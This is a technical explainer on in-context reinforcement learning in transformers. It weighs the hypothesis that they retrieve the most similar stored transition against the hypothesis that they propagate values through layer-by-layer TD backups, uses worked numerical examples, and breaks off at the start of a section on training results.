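# Do transformers infer state-action values from examples in their context, or look up the most similar past transition?

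## What it means to estimate value from a prompt of transitions

A network doing in-context reinforcement learning improves at a new task by using records of experience in that task, while its weights stay fixed. The network is usually a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Its prompt, or context, contains transitions, each of which records the state an agent was in, the action it took, the reward it received and the state it reached next. A query follows the transitions and is either a state alone or a state with an action. The network then outputs either an estimate of future reward or an action.

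Such networks often give good answers about environments they were not trained on, but how they do so is much less clear. A transformer could search the context for the transition most like the query and repeat what happened there. It could also chain transitions together, so that a reward in one transition raises the estimated value of states several steps earlier, which is roughly how reinforcement learning algorithms work. Or it could recognise a familiar kind of task and do very little searching or chaining. These procedures give the same answers on many prompts, so good answers alone are weak evidence of which one a transformer uses.

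### Values, backups and updates

Reinforcement learning usually models an environment as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for the next state and reward given the current state and action. "Markov" means that nothing earlier affects those probabilities. Under this assumption, two visits to the same state are interchangeable, whatever path led to each.

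A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from there on, with later ones discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away counts 0.81 times as much as an immediate one. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and the state-action value Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards.

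Both quantities depend on the policy. The behaviour policy produced the transitions in the context, but the query may concern either that policy or the best possible one. Data from an unskilled agent can still support estimates for a skilled one, provided the unskilled agent at least occasionally took the actions the skilled one would take.

Values at neighbouring states constrain each other through the Bellman equation:

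Q(s,a) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over the environment's possible outcomes. For the optimal policy, V(s′) is the largest Q(s′,a′) among the actions a′ available in s′. A learner doesn't know the true V(s′), so it uses its current estimate. Computing r + γV(s′) with this estimate is called a backup, and repeated backups carry information about reward from later states to earlier ones.

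Temporal difference (TD) learning moves the old estimate part of the way towards its backup:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

The step size α sets how far the estimate moves, and the bracketed term is the TD error. The Monte Carlo method instead waits for the episode to end and uses the observed return Gₜ as the target. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates the difference with a drive home. A driver leaves work expecting a 30-minute trip, sits in a jam for 25 minutes and now expects to need another 25. A Monte Carlo learner has to get home before revising the original estimate, while a TD learner can immediately shift it from 30 towards 50, using the new prediction to correct the old one.

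Q-learning applies the same idea to actions and backs up the best action in the next state:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Q-learning takes the maximum over actions a′, so it estimates the value of optimal behaviour even from data that another policy produced. Sarsa, a related algorithm, instead uses the value of the action the agent actually took next.

### Attention as weighted lookup, and layers as rounds

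A transformer represents each item in its context, here each transition, as a vector. An attention layer derives three more vectors from it, by convention a query q, a key k and a value v. (This "value" is simply content to pass on and has no connection with V or Q.) To update an item, the layer compares that item's query with all the keys, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and averages the value vectors accordingly:

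output = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√D) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√D)

D is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax converts the scores to weights. Theorists often study linear attention, which drops the softmax and uses the raw scores.

Suppose the keys encode states and actions and the value vectors encode rewards. A query built from (s,a) then returns an average of the recorded rewards, weighted by similarity. As the weights concentrate on the closest transition, the output approaches that transition's reward. *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* (2024) proves that one layer can be trained to do this for prediction from labelled examples.

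Each layer adds its output to the vectors it received, so the next layer compares and averages the updated vectors. In one layer, the record of a step into a state can take in information from the context about steps out of that state. In the next layer, records of the preceding step can take in the updated version. Reward information could travel backwards this way, one step per layer. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *One for All*, construct weights under which every layer performs exactly one TD update, starting from value estimates of zero. Attention is therefore compatible with both inferring values and looking up the most similar transition, and experiments are needed to determine what a trained network does with it.

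### Where such models come from

The training routes differ in what the network has to output, and this affects what anyone can later measure.

One approach is to train a transformer to imitate a learning algorithm. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced Algorithm Distillation, which first trains an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on many separate tasks and saves its whole history on each. A transformer then learns to predict the next action from the preceding history. Because the source algorithm improves over the course of its history, the transformer can predict its actions accurately only by improving too. One test task is a dark room, a 9 × 9 grid in which the agent observes its own coordinates but must find the goal by exploring until it receives a reward. *Transformers Provably Implement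 In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) trains linear attention to reproduce a teacher algorithm's updates, including those of Sarsa, rather than its actions.

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) removes the learner from training. Its Decision-Pretrained Transformer receives a set of transitions and a query state, and is trained to predict the optimal action for that state. The labels contain no values or intermediate steps of an algorithm. Both this method and Algorithm Distillation now have versions that span several domains. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) scales up training on optimal actions and reports better results than earlier scaled versions of Algorithm Distillation.

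Other researchers train the network to output values. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use TD learning across many random tasks to teach a transformer to estimate V for a fixed policy. Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, train on Q-learning targets so that the network returns a Q-value for each action. Lin and colleagues say that training on these Bellman targets does not imply that their network performs Bellman backups as it reads the prompt, because the training procedure computes the backup and the attention layers can produce the correct value by any method.

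Large language models, by contrast, are trained mainly to predict text, with no value function as a target. They continue a prompt of transitions as they would any other document.

An experimenter can directly compare the values a model outputs with calculated values. If the model outputs actions instead, the experimenter learns only which action it ranks highest, and so has to test it on a choice where the candidate procedures would select different actions.

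### Two episodes, four answers

A small case makes the disagreement concrete. Let γ = 0.9 and let terminal states be worth 0. The context holds two episodes:

- Episode 1: from s1, the action right gives reward 0 and leads to s2. From s2, down gives reward 0 and leads to a dead end.
- Episode 2: from s3, right gives reward 0 and leads to s2. From s2, up gives reward 1 and leads to the goal.

The query is Q(s1, right). Neither episode runs from s1 to the goal, although the records between them describe a route.

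| Procedure | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the immediate reward | reward recorded for (s1, right) | 0 |
| Retrieve the observed return | 0 + 0.9 × 0 | 0 |
| Back up the average action at s2 | 0 + 0.9 × (0 + 1)/2 | 0.45 |
| Back up the best action at s2 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 | 0.9 |

The zeros match what happened after s1. The other two answers require stitching, which here means joining the first half of episode 1 to the second half of episode 2 at s2. Stitching requires several episodes in the context. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that sequence models conditioned on a single trajectory cannot stitch without strong assumptions.

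Whether 0.45 or 0.9 is right depends on the policy. The behaviour policy went up once and down once at s2, so on this evidence an agent that keeps following it can expect 0.5 from s2 and 0.45 from s1. An agent that picks the better action can expect 0.9 from s1. Other policies give values in between. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026) replaces the hard maximum of Q-learning with a Boltzmann-weighted average, which gives better actions exponentially more weight. With weights proportional to the exponential of each action's value, up would get a weight of about 0.73 and the value from s1 would be about 0.66.

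Stitching depends on the Markov assumption. Suppose the agent picks up a key in s3 and needs it to open a locked door on the way up from s2. An agent that reaches s2 from s1 doesn't have the key, so the description "s2" omits something that matters, and 0 becomes the better estimate. When the description is complete, the backed-up value has a clear statistical justification, because it would be exactly correct if the transition frequencies in the context were the true probabilities. The average of observed returns fits the recorded returns best, but it doesn't use the information about s2 from episode 2.

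The numbers distinguish retrieval from backups less reliably than the table suggests. A Sarsa backup on episode 1 would give 0, because it would use the next recorded action, down. Retrieval can also look like a backup if the network represents s1 and s3 as similar states, which is quite likely if they are neighbouring cells in a grid. The return observed after (s3, right) was 0.9, so a similarity-weighted average would give 0.45 with half its weight on that transition and close to 0.9 with nearly all its weight there, without using s2 in either case. The example separates retrieval from backups only if the network represents s1 and s3 as unrelated.

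For a model that outputs actions, the same prompt needs a third episode, in which going left from s1 ends the episode with a reward of 0.5. Retrieving either rewards or returns then favours left. The average backup also favours left, with a value of 0.5 against 0.45 for right. Only the best-action backup favours right.

### The rival hypotheses

Retrieval, stated precisely, means that the answer is a weighted average of outcomes already attached to the transitions in the context:

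Q̂(s,a) = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ

The weight wᵢ grows with the similarity between the query and transition i, measured by a kernel, and the weights sum to one. If the closest transition gets all the weight, this is nearest-neighbour lookup. The stored outcome yᵢ may be the immediate reward rᵢ or the return Gᵢ that followed. A model that outputs actions can instead add up the weights of the transitions in which each action was taken and choose the action with the largest total. In effect, this copies what the behaviour policy did in similar states.

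The choice of yᵢ matters because it determines how much delayed reward the estimate includes. Reward retrieval leaves out everything after the next step. Return retrieval includes delayed reward, but only along the path that one episode followed. It also requires returns in the context. Lee and colleagues define their context as a collection of separate transitions, and a single transition does not contain the return. A network given such a prompt would first have to work out which step followed which and add up the rewards, which is some of the linking that the retrieval hypothesis was supposed to avoid.

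Value propagation means that the estimate for a state depends on the estimates for its successors, and that these depend in turn on transitions elsewhere in the context, including those from other episodes. Starting from Q₀ = 0, one round for a recorded transition is

Qₖ₊₁(s,a) = r + γ Vₖ(s′)

where Vₖ(s′) is the average or the maximum of the current action values at s′. In the two-episode prompt, the first round sets Q(s2, up) to 1 and leaves Q(s1, right) at 0. Only the second round produces 0.45 or 0.9. A network that ran out of layers after a single round would look like a retriever on this query even though its computation was of the propagating type. The hypothesis also makes a counterfactual claim: if the reward at the goal changes from 1 to 2 and nothing else in the prompt changes, the answer for (s1, right) should double. Retrieval with all its weight on s1 predicts no change at all.

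The model may do neither. Moeini and colleagues describe a hypothesis about earlier systems that generalised poorly: the network identifies which training tasks the new one resembles and acts as if it were in one of those. This too is a kind of nearest-neighbour matching, but the neighbours are whole tasks stored in the weights, where retrieval compares individual transitions in the prompt. A probabilistic version treats the context D as evidence about which task is in force:

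P(a | s, D) = Σ P(task | D) · P(a is optimal in s for that task)

The sum is over the tasks that training made plausible. For a single decision, drawing an action from this distribution is equivalent to drawing a task from the posterior and acting optimally in it, which is called posterior sampling. Lee and colleagues prove that the Decision-Pretrained Transformer is equivalent to posterior sampling under certain conditions. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) tests this equivalence in multi-armed bandits, which are one-step problems with several actions and no change of state.

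A network could produce any number in the table by recognising the task. If the goal lay above the junction in every training maze, the network could answer 0.9 for (s1, right) as soon as it recognised the layout. It would not need to back up values while reading the prompt, and might not need episode 2, because the planning happened during training, when the labels supplied the right answer for each kind of task. It could also take other shortcuts, such as reading the goal's coordinates and estimating how far away it is.

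Bandit tasks are poorly suited to distinguishing retrieval from propagation. Each episode lasts one step, so the reward equals the return and there is no successor state to back up value from.

### Why a falling error curve does not settle the matter

The most common evidence that a network learns in context is that its answers improve as the context grows. Wang and colleagues measured the value error of a 15-layer transformer on 300 randomly generated tasks that differed in their states, transitions, rewards and policies. The transformer used the same weights for every task, and its error fell as the context lengthened. They reason that the weights cannot contain so many different value functions, and that the only plausible explanation seems to be that the network runs some policy evaluation algorithm as it processes the prompt.

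The argument correctly rules out a network that ignores its context, and Wang and colleagues do not rest their case for TD on this curve, since they go on to examine the weights. But "some policy evaluation algorithm" covers more than TD. It includes averaging the returns of past visits, which also improves with data. Sutton and Barto's chapter on Monte Carlo methods notes that the standard deviation of the error falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of returns averaged. With continuous states, nearest-neighbour lookup improves too, because a longer context tends to contain a closer neighbour for any query. Task recognition also improves, because each further transition eliminates some of the candidate tasks. A network cannot recognise an individual task when every test task is freshly generated, but it can still learn what values are typical of the family and adjust from there.

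The level at which the error settles is more informative than the fact that it falls. Reward retrieval approaches the average immediate reward, so its error levels off well above zero when rewards are delayed. Return retrieval has no such floor when the query is about the behaviour policy. Suppose we add 100 episodes to the two-episode prompt, each starting with (s1, right) and then going up or down from s2 with equal probability. Each return is 0 or 0.9, so their average will be close to 0.45, with a standard error of about 0.045. A network that averages returns and a network that backs up the average action now give nearly the same answer, although their answers differed by 0.45 when s1 had appeared only once. If the query is about the best behaviour, retrieval and backup still give different answers, because the average return tends to 0.45 while backing up the best action gives 0.9. But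 the error curve measures policy evaluation on the behaviour policy's own data, where the two procedures are hardest to tell apart in the long contexts that give the network its lowest error.

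## The case that the model retrieves similar transitions

Retrieval is the simplest explanation of how a transformer answers a query about an unfamiliar environment. A single attention layer can perform it, and gradient descent tends to produce it, sometimes even when the training task required more than retrieval. Agents that only look up the closest recorded state have beaten large trained networks in games that were new to both. Copying one success may also solve many of the tasks researchers use to test in-context reinforcement learning.

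### Attention as kernel regression

Statisticians were averaging outcomes by similarity long before transformers existed. Given recorded inputs kᵢ with outcomes yᵢ, the Nadaraya-Watson estimator of 1964 predicts the outcome at a new input q as

ŷ(q) = Σᵢ K(q − kᵢ) yᵢ / Σⱼ K(q − kⱼ)

A common choice for the kernel K is the Gaussian, K(u) = exp(−‖u‖²/2h²), where the bandwidth h sets how fast the score falls with distance. Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, show how this becomes softmax attention when all queries and keys have length one. The squared distance ‖q − kᵢ‖² is then 2 − 2 q·kᵢ, so

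K(q − kᵢ) = exp(−1/h²) · exp(q·kᵢ/h²)

The factor exp(−1/h²) is the same for every transition and cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. That leaves

ŷ(q) = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/h²) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/h²)

These are the softmax attention weights, with h² in place of √D. If the value vectors contain stored rewards, the layer's output is a kernel estimate of the reward at the query. If the keys differ in length, each weight has an extra factor of exp(‖kᵢ‖²/2h²), which gives transitions with longer keys more weight whatever the query is.

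Shrinking h turns the average into a lookup. Let k₁ be the key closest to the query. The weight of any other transition relative to it is

wᵢ/w₁ = exp(−(q·k₁ − q·kᵢ)/h²)

The difference q·k₁ − q·kᵢ is positive, so the ratio goes to zero as h does, and the estimate approaches the nearest neighbour's outcome. Suppose three transitions have similarity scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and outcomes of 1, 0 and 0. The estimate is 0.42 at h² = 1, 0.73 at h² = 0.1, and above 0.999 at h² = 0.01.

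The divisor √D is fixed, so to get the effect of a smaller one, a network has to learn longer queries and keys, which multiply all the scores. With D = 64 and vectors of length one, an identical transition would get only 1.28 times the weight of the most dissimilar one possible. There are also cases between a broad average and a single neighbour. Santos and colleagues show that a layer that keeps only the k highest scores performs a k-nearest-neighbour regression.

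The classical Nadaraya-Watson estimator measures distance between raw inputs, whereas attention learns its measure of similarity from the outcomes it has to predict, as *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) stresses. This makes the retrieval hypothesis harder to refute, because a network that has learned to place states with similar prospects close together can give sensible values by retrieval even for states that look nothing alike. *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (2025) proves that a transformer can implement the Nadaraya-Watson estimator with no approximation error, and reports a strong correlation between attention scores and a Gaussian kernel in examples with 8, 16 and 32 context points.

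### Rewards, returns or actions

An average over similar past transitions estimates different quantities depending on what the network stores as the outcome. If it stores immediate rewards, the average is all a bandit task requires, and it is a usable guide to action in environments that give small rewards for progress. In a maze with one reward at the goal, the average is zero almost everywhere and gives no reason to prefer one first step to another.

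Averaged returns approach Q(s,a) for the behaviour policy. By the policy improvement theorem, an agent that takes the action with the highest average does at least as well as that policy. A model that retrieves and averages returns can therefore outperform the agent that produced its data, so outperforming the data is not in itself evidence of value propagation. The improvement stops after one round, though, because the averages are for an agent that goes back to its old behaviour after the first action. They are too low for any action that leads to high returns only if later choices improve too.

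A model that retrieves actions copies the behaviour policy without using rewards. This works very well when an expert produced the context, but it reproduces random behaviour when the data came from a random agent.

None of these can stitch, however the network measures similarity. Suppose two episodes pass through the same middle state. One earns 1 before reaching it and nothing afterwards, while the other earns nothing before and 1 afterwards. Without discounting, both have a return of 1 from the start, and their returns from the middle state are 0 and 1. An agent that follows the rewarded half of each would collect 2. But a weighted average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it, and the largest return in the context is 1. The same limit applies to averages of stored rewards, and stored actions contain no values. (The earlier two-episode prompt is less decisive, because one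 of its recorded returns already equals the stitched value.) A transformer could rescale the average afterwards, but a fixed rescaling would make its answers wrong on prompts with nothing to stitch.

### What training finds

Attention can express retrieval, but training may not produce it. The 2024 paper on one-nearest-neighbour prediction proved that training can do so for a single neighbour. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (Wu and Cao, 2026) extended the result to several neighbours. In its setup, the context consists of points on a unit sphere labelled +1 or −1, and the correct answer for a new point is the majority label among its K nearest neighbours.

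A one-layer transformer cannot take a majority vote among the K nearest points in a single pass for odd K of 3 or more, even when the points are well separated. For K = 3, suppose points B and C are slightly further from the query than point A. If these are the three nearest points, B and C must be able to outvote A, so their combined weight has to exceed A's. If two other points then move closer to the query than A, A is the third nearest and B and C no longer have a vote. When the two closest points disagree, A decides the result, so its weight has to exceed that of B and C combined. But A, B and C haven't moved, and apart from a factor that all points share, a point's weight depends only on its own distance, so no fixed weights can satisfy both requirements.

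Chain of thought avoids the problem. Here, this means running the layer repeatedly and appending each output vector to the input. At every step, the layer attends to the nearest neighbour it hasn't used yet, adds that neighbour's label to a running total, and adds the neighbour's position marker to the query. The attention scores reward similarity, with a coefficient α, and penalise overlap with markers already in the query, with a coefficient β. Training drives the ratio β/α towards −2. Similarities between unit vectors run from −1 to 1, so a penalty of 2 is enough to rank every used neighbour below all the unused ones. After K steps, the sign of the total gives the majority vote.

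Wu and Cao prove that gradient descent starting from all zeros reaches these weights, even though the training target covers only the first step. In their experiments with 40 context points, the step-by-step model scored 99.8% for K = 3 and 98.3% for K = 5. Models trained to answer in one pass scored 74.7% and 68.8%. With random labels, a predictor that always copied the single nearest neighbour would score 75% and 68.75%, so the one-pass models had apparently learned to do the same. Adding a second layer or three more attention heads barely changed their scores.

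For the retrieval hypothesis, this collapse is probably more important than the theorem. The networks had a target that a single neighbour couldn't meet, yet they still became nearest-neighbour predictors. Most in-context reinforcement learners also answer in one pass. However, the setting differs greatly from reinforcement learning. The data are synthetic, the proof keeps part of the layer fixed during training, and the first-step target includes the marker of the correct neighbour, which identifies the point to fetch. Each context point also has a finished label and no successor, so propagation would not have helped.

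### Copying what followed the last match

Language models can retrieve from earlier in a sequence using induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. If "Mrs" was followed by "Dalloway" earlier in a text, the head raises the probability of "Dalloway" the next time "Mrs" appears. Some heads match the last two or three tokens (an n-gram) instead of only one.

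The same operation on a record of experience finds the last visit to the current state and retrieves what happened next. Transformers can take a long time to develop induction heads, so Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (*N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, 2024) built the matching directly into one layer of an Algorithm Distillation model. Each of their tokens combines the previous action, the previous reward and the current state, so the token after a match contains the action the agent took last time, the reward it received and the state it reached. For environments with camera images, they first trained a separate network to convert each image into a grid of codes, and counted two images as a match only if all their codes were identical.

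The modified model needed much less training data. In Key-to-Door, a grid world where the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, it reached a return of about 1.8 out of 2 after training on 7.5 million transitions. The original Algorithm Distillation model needed 204.8 million, or 27 times as many, for a similar score. The ratio is approximate because Zisman and colleagues read the original score off a published graph and assumed every episode ran to its maximum length. In one version of the dark room, random search found near-optimal settings for the modified model after about 20 tries, compared with more than 400 for the unmodified model. Neither model could generalise from only 10 training goals.

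They also ran a control that shuffled the matches, so that the layer attended to the wrong records. In a three-dimensional version of the dark room, models with the matches intact scored 0.71 to 0.76, compared with 0.51 for the shuffled model and 0.52 for a model without the layer. So the benefit comes from finding the right records rather than from the extra parameters. Matching two or three steps of history was no better than matching one, which suggests that the task needs little more than recognising the current state.

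This is good evidence that lookup is useful for in-context reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence about what an unmodified transformer does, because the experimenters built the mechanism into the network. The rest of the network is ordinary attention layers, which can do more with the retrieved records than copy them. A matched record also includes the next state, which another round of lookup would need to continue along the path.

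### Agents that act from stored experience

Reinforcement learning had agents of this kind before anyone applied transformers to it. In episodic control, the agent keeps a table of the highest return that has followed each action in each state, and updates it after every episode. In a familiar state, it takes the action with the highest entry. In a new state, it estimates each action's return by averaging the entries of the nearest stored states. Such agents typically learn faster than deep Q-networks early on, because one success changes their behaviour immediately, but they often fall behind later. Keeping the highest return also makes sense only if outcomes are fairly predictable, because otherwise the table fills up with lucky results.

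Because the agent consults its table at every step, it can follow a stitched route without having estimated the route's value. In the two episodes that share a middle state, both opening moves have an entry of 1, so the agent may well choose the one that earns its reward early. At the middle state, the table shows that one continuation earned 0 and the other 1, and the agent takes the better one. It collects 2, although the table's entry for its opening move was 1. So an agent that completes a route absent from its context hasn't necessarily propagated value. Its underestimate shows up only when there is a competing option. If a third opening move had a recorded return of 1.5, the agent would take that and miss the better route.

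Retrieving actions can work even better when the demonstrations are good. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *REGENT*, tested Retrieve and Play, an agent with no trained policy that finds the closest state in a few expert demonstrations and repeats the expert's action. It outperformed JAT, an open-source version of DeepMind's generalist agent Gato, on simulated robot-arm tasks and Atari games that JAT hadn't seen in training. This held even when JAT had five to ten times as much training data as the paper's own system, and even after JAT was fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. On a set of procedurally generated games, Retrieve and Play also beat a transformer that received the demonstrations in its context.

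The agent wasn't just replaying a fixed sequence of moves. In the Atari games and the generated games, the environment sometimes ignored the chosen action and repeated the previous one, with a probability of 5% or 20%. After such a repeat, the rest of a fixed sequence would no longer match the state of the game, but an agent that looks up its current state at every step can often recover.

Sridhar and colleagues then combined the lookup with a transformer that reads the 19 nearest states. If d is the distance to the closest one, on a scale from 0 to 1, the combined policy is

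π = exp(−10d) · (retrieved action) + (1 − exp(−10d)) · (transformer's action)

At d = 0.1, the retrieved action has a weight of 0.37. Combining lookup with the transformer consistently beat lookup alone. But when the researchers removed the lookup term, the transformer did no better than a random agent in unfamiliar environments, although it had been trained to use retrieved neighbours. These results only partly support the retrieval hypothesis. Lookup is clearly a strong strategy, but this transformer did not learn to use the right examples reliably in new settings, even when it was given them.

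These agents also had expert actions to copy, so they didn't have to work out which actions were good. The method's guarantee weakens quickly as episodes get longer. The combined agent's loss relative to the expert is proven to be at most the smaller of H and H²(1 − exp(−10d)), where H is the number of steps in an episode and d is now the distance from the most isolated state to its nearest demonstration. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent can't lose more than H anyway, so for a 50-step episode the bound is useful only if d is below about 0.002. In practice, every method struggled with Space Invaders and Star Gunner, where episodes last about ten times as long as in Pong.

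### When the context already contains values

Interpolation can produce good Q-values for delayed rewards if another system has already done the backups. *TabQL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works this way. The method first trains an ordinary deep Q-network through repeated Q-learning updates to its weights. It records each state and action the agent visits in a table, along with the network's current estimate of Q(s,a). After a warm-up period, a tabular foundation model chooses the actions instead. This model is a transformer with frozen weights, pretrained to predict a missing entry in a synthetic table from the other rows, with no reinforcement learning problems in its training.

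The method reached near-optimal scores on three small grid worlds and a pole-balancing task, after far fewer interactions than the deep Q-networks it was compared with. Scores often jumped within a few steps of the handover. Liu and colleagues call the procedure in-context Bellman inference, but by their own description the model receives only states and actions as inputs and Q-estimates as labels. They reserve the rewards and next states for their theoretical analysis, so the model cannot compute a Bellman backup. It can smooth out noise in the labels by comparing neighbouring rows, and they explain its success in much the same way in their appendix.

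The method's main failure is consistent with retrieval of similar transitions. In a taxi simulation, handing over after 3,000 steps left the agent with a poor policy that it never corrected, while handing over after 5,000 steps or more led to optimal behaviour. An early handover fills the table with biased labels, and adding more rows with the same bias doesn't help. A model that computed values from rewards and next states could have detected that the labels were inconsistent.

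Other evidence suggests that tabular models can work by weighted averaging. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces the last stage of such a model with an explicit kernel average of the labels in the context. The modified model performed about as well as the existing models across 55 benchmark datasets. However, the layers below that average had already processed the labels and could use them to adjust the representation of each row. A transformer could in principle back up values in its lower layers and end with a lookup, so an averaging step at the output doesn't rule out propagation.

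### Is one success enough?

A simple rule could explain some of the results in Algorithm Distillation, which many readers took to show that a transformer had learned to run a reinforcement learning algorithm. The dark-room tasks differ only in where the goal is, and a single rewarded step in the context reveals its location. If the agent found a reward in an earlier episode, it could go back to that place, and otherwise it could wander around. An agent following this rule would improve from one episode to the next, as a reinforcement learner does, without estimating any values.

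The retrieval rule can also explain a comparison that seemed to favour the stronger interpretation. Laskin and colleagues trained another transformer on expert demonstrations alone, and it failed to adapt to new goals. Experts nearly always succeed, so their histories, unlike a learner's, contain few failures from which a network could learn to respond differently to success and failure. An agent that trained only on finding a location and then learned in context to collect keys and open boxes would be more persuasive evidence of a general algorithm.

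Key-to-Door, which Algorithm Distillation also solves after training on that environment, is the obvious counterexample to the simplest retrieval rule, though a slightly longer rule still works. An agent that went straight to where the last successful episode ended would reach the door without the key. The observation doesn't include whether the agent has the key, so the right move from a given square can change during an episode, and the nearest record of that square may come from the wrong half of an episode. The agent therefore needs memory, as Zisman and colleagues point out. The longer rule is to go to where the first reward came, then to where the second came. The grid allows about 6,500 combinations of key and door locations, but one complete success shows the agent both locations.

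Randomness is a more serious problem for copying. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, while another always gives 0.5. An agent that repeats its best episode will choose the first action after a single reward of 1, and will then get 0.1 on average. Averaging many returns would correct this mistake, so this is an argument against copying a single success but not against retrieval in general.

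Success is harder to explain by retrieval when the context contains no successful episode from the query's state. In an open room, one rewarded transition is enough, because the agent can head directly for the goal. In a room with walls, the agent may know where the goal is but have no record of a complete route to it, only fragments from different episodes that happen to intersect. It can still reach the goal by looking up its current state at each step if the recorded returns point to the right move at every junction. But if the best first move has only ever led to failure, the returns point to the wrong move, and no reweighting of them will give the best move its true value.

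## The case that the model propagates value through the context

TD learning can credit a first move that has only led to failure, because it carries reward back from other episodes that pass through the same later states. The strongest evidence that a transformer can learn to do this while reading a prompt comes from Wang and colleagues. They worked out which weights would make every layer perform a TD update, then trained small networks from random weights, and training produced nearly the same weights they had worked out.

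### The prompt and the two weight matrices

The task is to estimate V(s) for a query state from transitions that one fixed policy produced. Because the policy is fixed, actions don't need to be modeled separately. The environment becomes a Markov reward process, in which each state has a reward and a set of probabilities for the next state.

A feature vector φ(s) of d numbers describes each state, and the value estimate is a weighted sum of those numbers, V(s) = w·φ(s). Learning a value function therefore means finding the d weights in w. If each state has a feature to itself, w is a table of values. If there are fewer features than states, raising the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for states with overlapping features.

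The prompt is a matrix Z with one column for each of the n transitions and a last column for the query:

transition i: ( φ(sᵢ), γφ(s′ᵢ), rᵢ )

query: ( φ(s_q), 0, 0 )

Each column has 2d + 1 entries, with the state's features on top, the discounted features of its successor below them and the reward at the bottom. A linear attention layer updates the matrix as follows:

Z ← Z + (1/n) P Z M (ZᵀQZ)

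The matrix Q sets how strongly each pair of columns interacts, and P sets what passes between them and where it goes. The fixed mask M prevents the query column from influencing the others. The network's answer is the negative of the bottom entry of the query column after the last layer.

In the construction, P is zero except for a 1 in its bottom right corner, so a layer reads and writes only the bottom row of Z. Q is zero except for two d × d blocks at the top, −Cᵀ on the left and Cᵀ next to it. C can be any matrix, but the simplest choice is α times the identity matrix, which makes α a step size. Wang and colleagues prove that the answer after l layers is then exactly wₗ·φ(s_q), where w₀ = 0 and

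wₗ₊₁ = wₗ + (α/n) Σᵢ [ rᵢ + γ wₗ·φ(s′ᵢ) − wₗ·φ(sᵢ) ] φ(sᵢ)

The bracketed term is the TD error of transition i. The formula describes batch TD, which averages the corrections from all transitions in the context and applies them together. Each layer performs one such update.

### How rewards turn into TD errors

The proof works by following the bottom row. Call the bottom entry of column i eᵢ. With the weights above, a layer changes it by

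eᵢ ← eᵢ + (α/n) Σⱼ eⱼ φ(sⱼ)·[ γφ(s′ᵢ) − φ(sᵢ) ]

At the start eᵢ is the reward rᵢ, which is also the TD error when every value estimate is zero. Suppose the bottom entries at some layer are the TD errors for the current w. A batch TD update would add (α/n) Σⱼ eⱼφ(sⱼ) to w. This would shift the estimates for sᵢ and s′ᵢ, and so change the TD error of transition i by the amount in the formula. After the layer, the bottom entries are the TD errors for the updated w, and the same argument applies to the next layer. The query column has no successor and no reward, so its bottom entry is always −w·φ(s_q), and the network's output needs a change of sign.

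The vector w never appears in the matrix. The network tracks it only through its effects on the errors and the query.

The two-episode prompt from earlier illustrates the process. In this example, s1, s2 and s3 each have their own coordinate, terminal states have all-zero features, γ = 0.9 and α = 2. The prompt has four transitions, but the table omits the one from s3 because it behaves just like the one from s1.

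| | Entry for s1 → s2 | Entry for s2 → dead end | Entry for s2 → goal | Estimate of V(s1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After one layer | 0.45 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After two layers | 0.225 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| After three layers | 0.1125 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3375 |

The first layer raises the estimate for s2 to 0.5, the average of its two outcomes. This creates an error of 0.45 at the transition from s1, which had zero reward, and the second layer begins to correct it. Further layers move the estimate for s1 towards 0.45, the value obtained by backing up the average action at s2. The errors for the two transitions from s2 never reach zero, because one transition was better than average and the other worse, but they cancel when the layer adds them.

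Depth limits how far ahead the estimate can look. Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, write out the result of L updates for the case where each state has its own coordinate and the corrections for a state are averaged over its visits:

V_L = r̂ + γP̂ r̂ + … + (γP̂)ᴸ⁻¹ r̂

Here r̂ contains the average reward in each state, and P̂ contains the transition frequencies in the context. The sum is the expected discounted reward over the next L steps. At γ = 0.9, the first three steps account for 27% of the total discount weight, the first 15 for 79%, and the first 30 for 96%.

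### What training found

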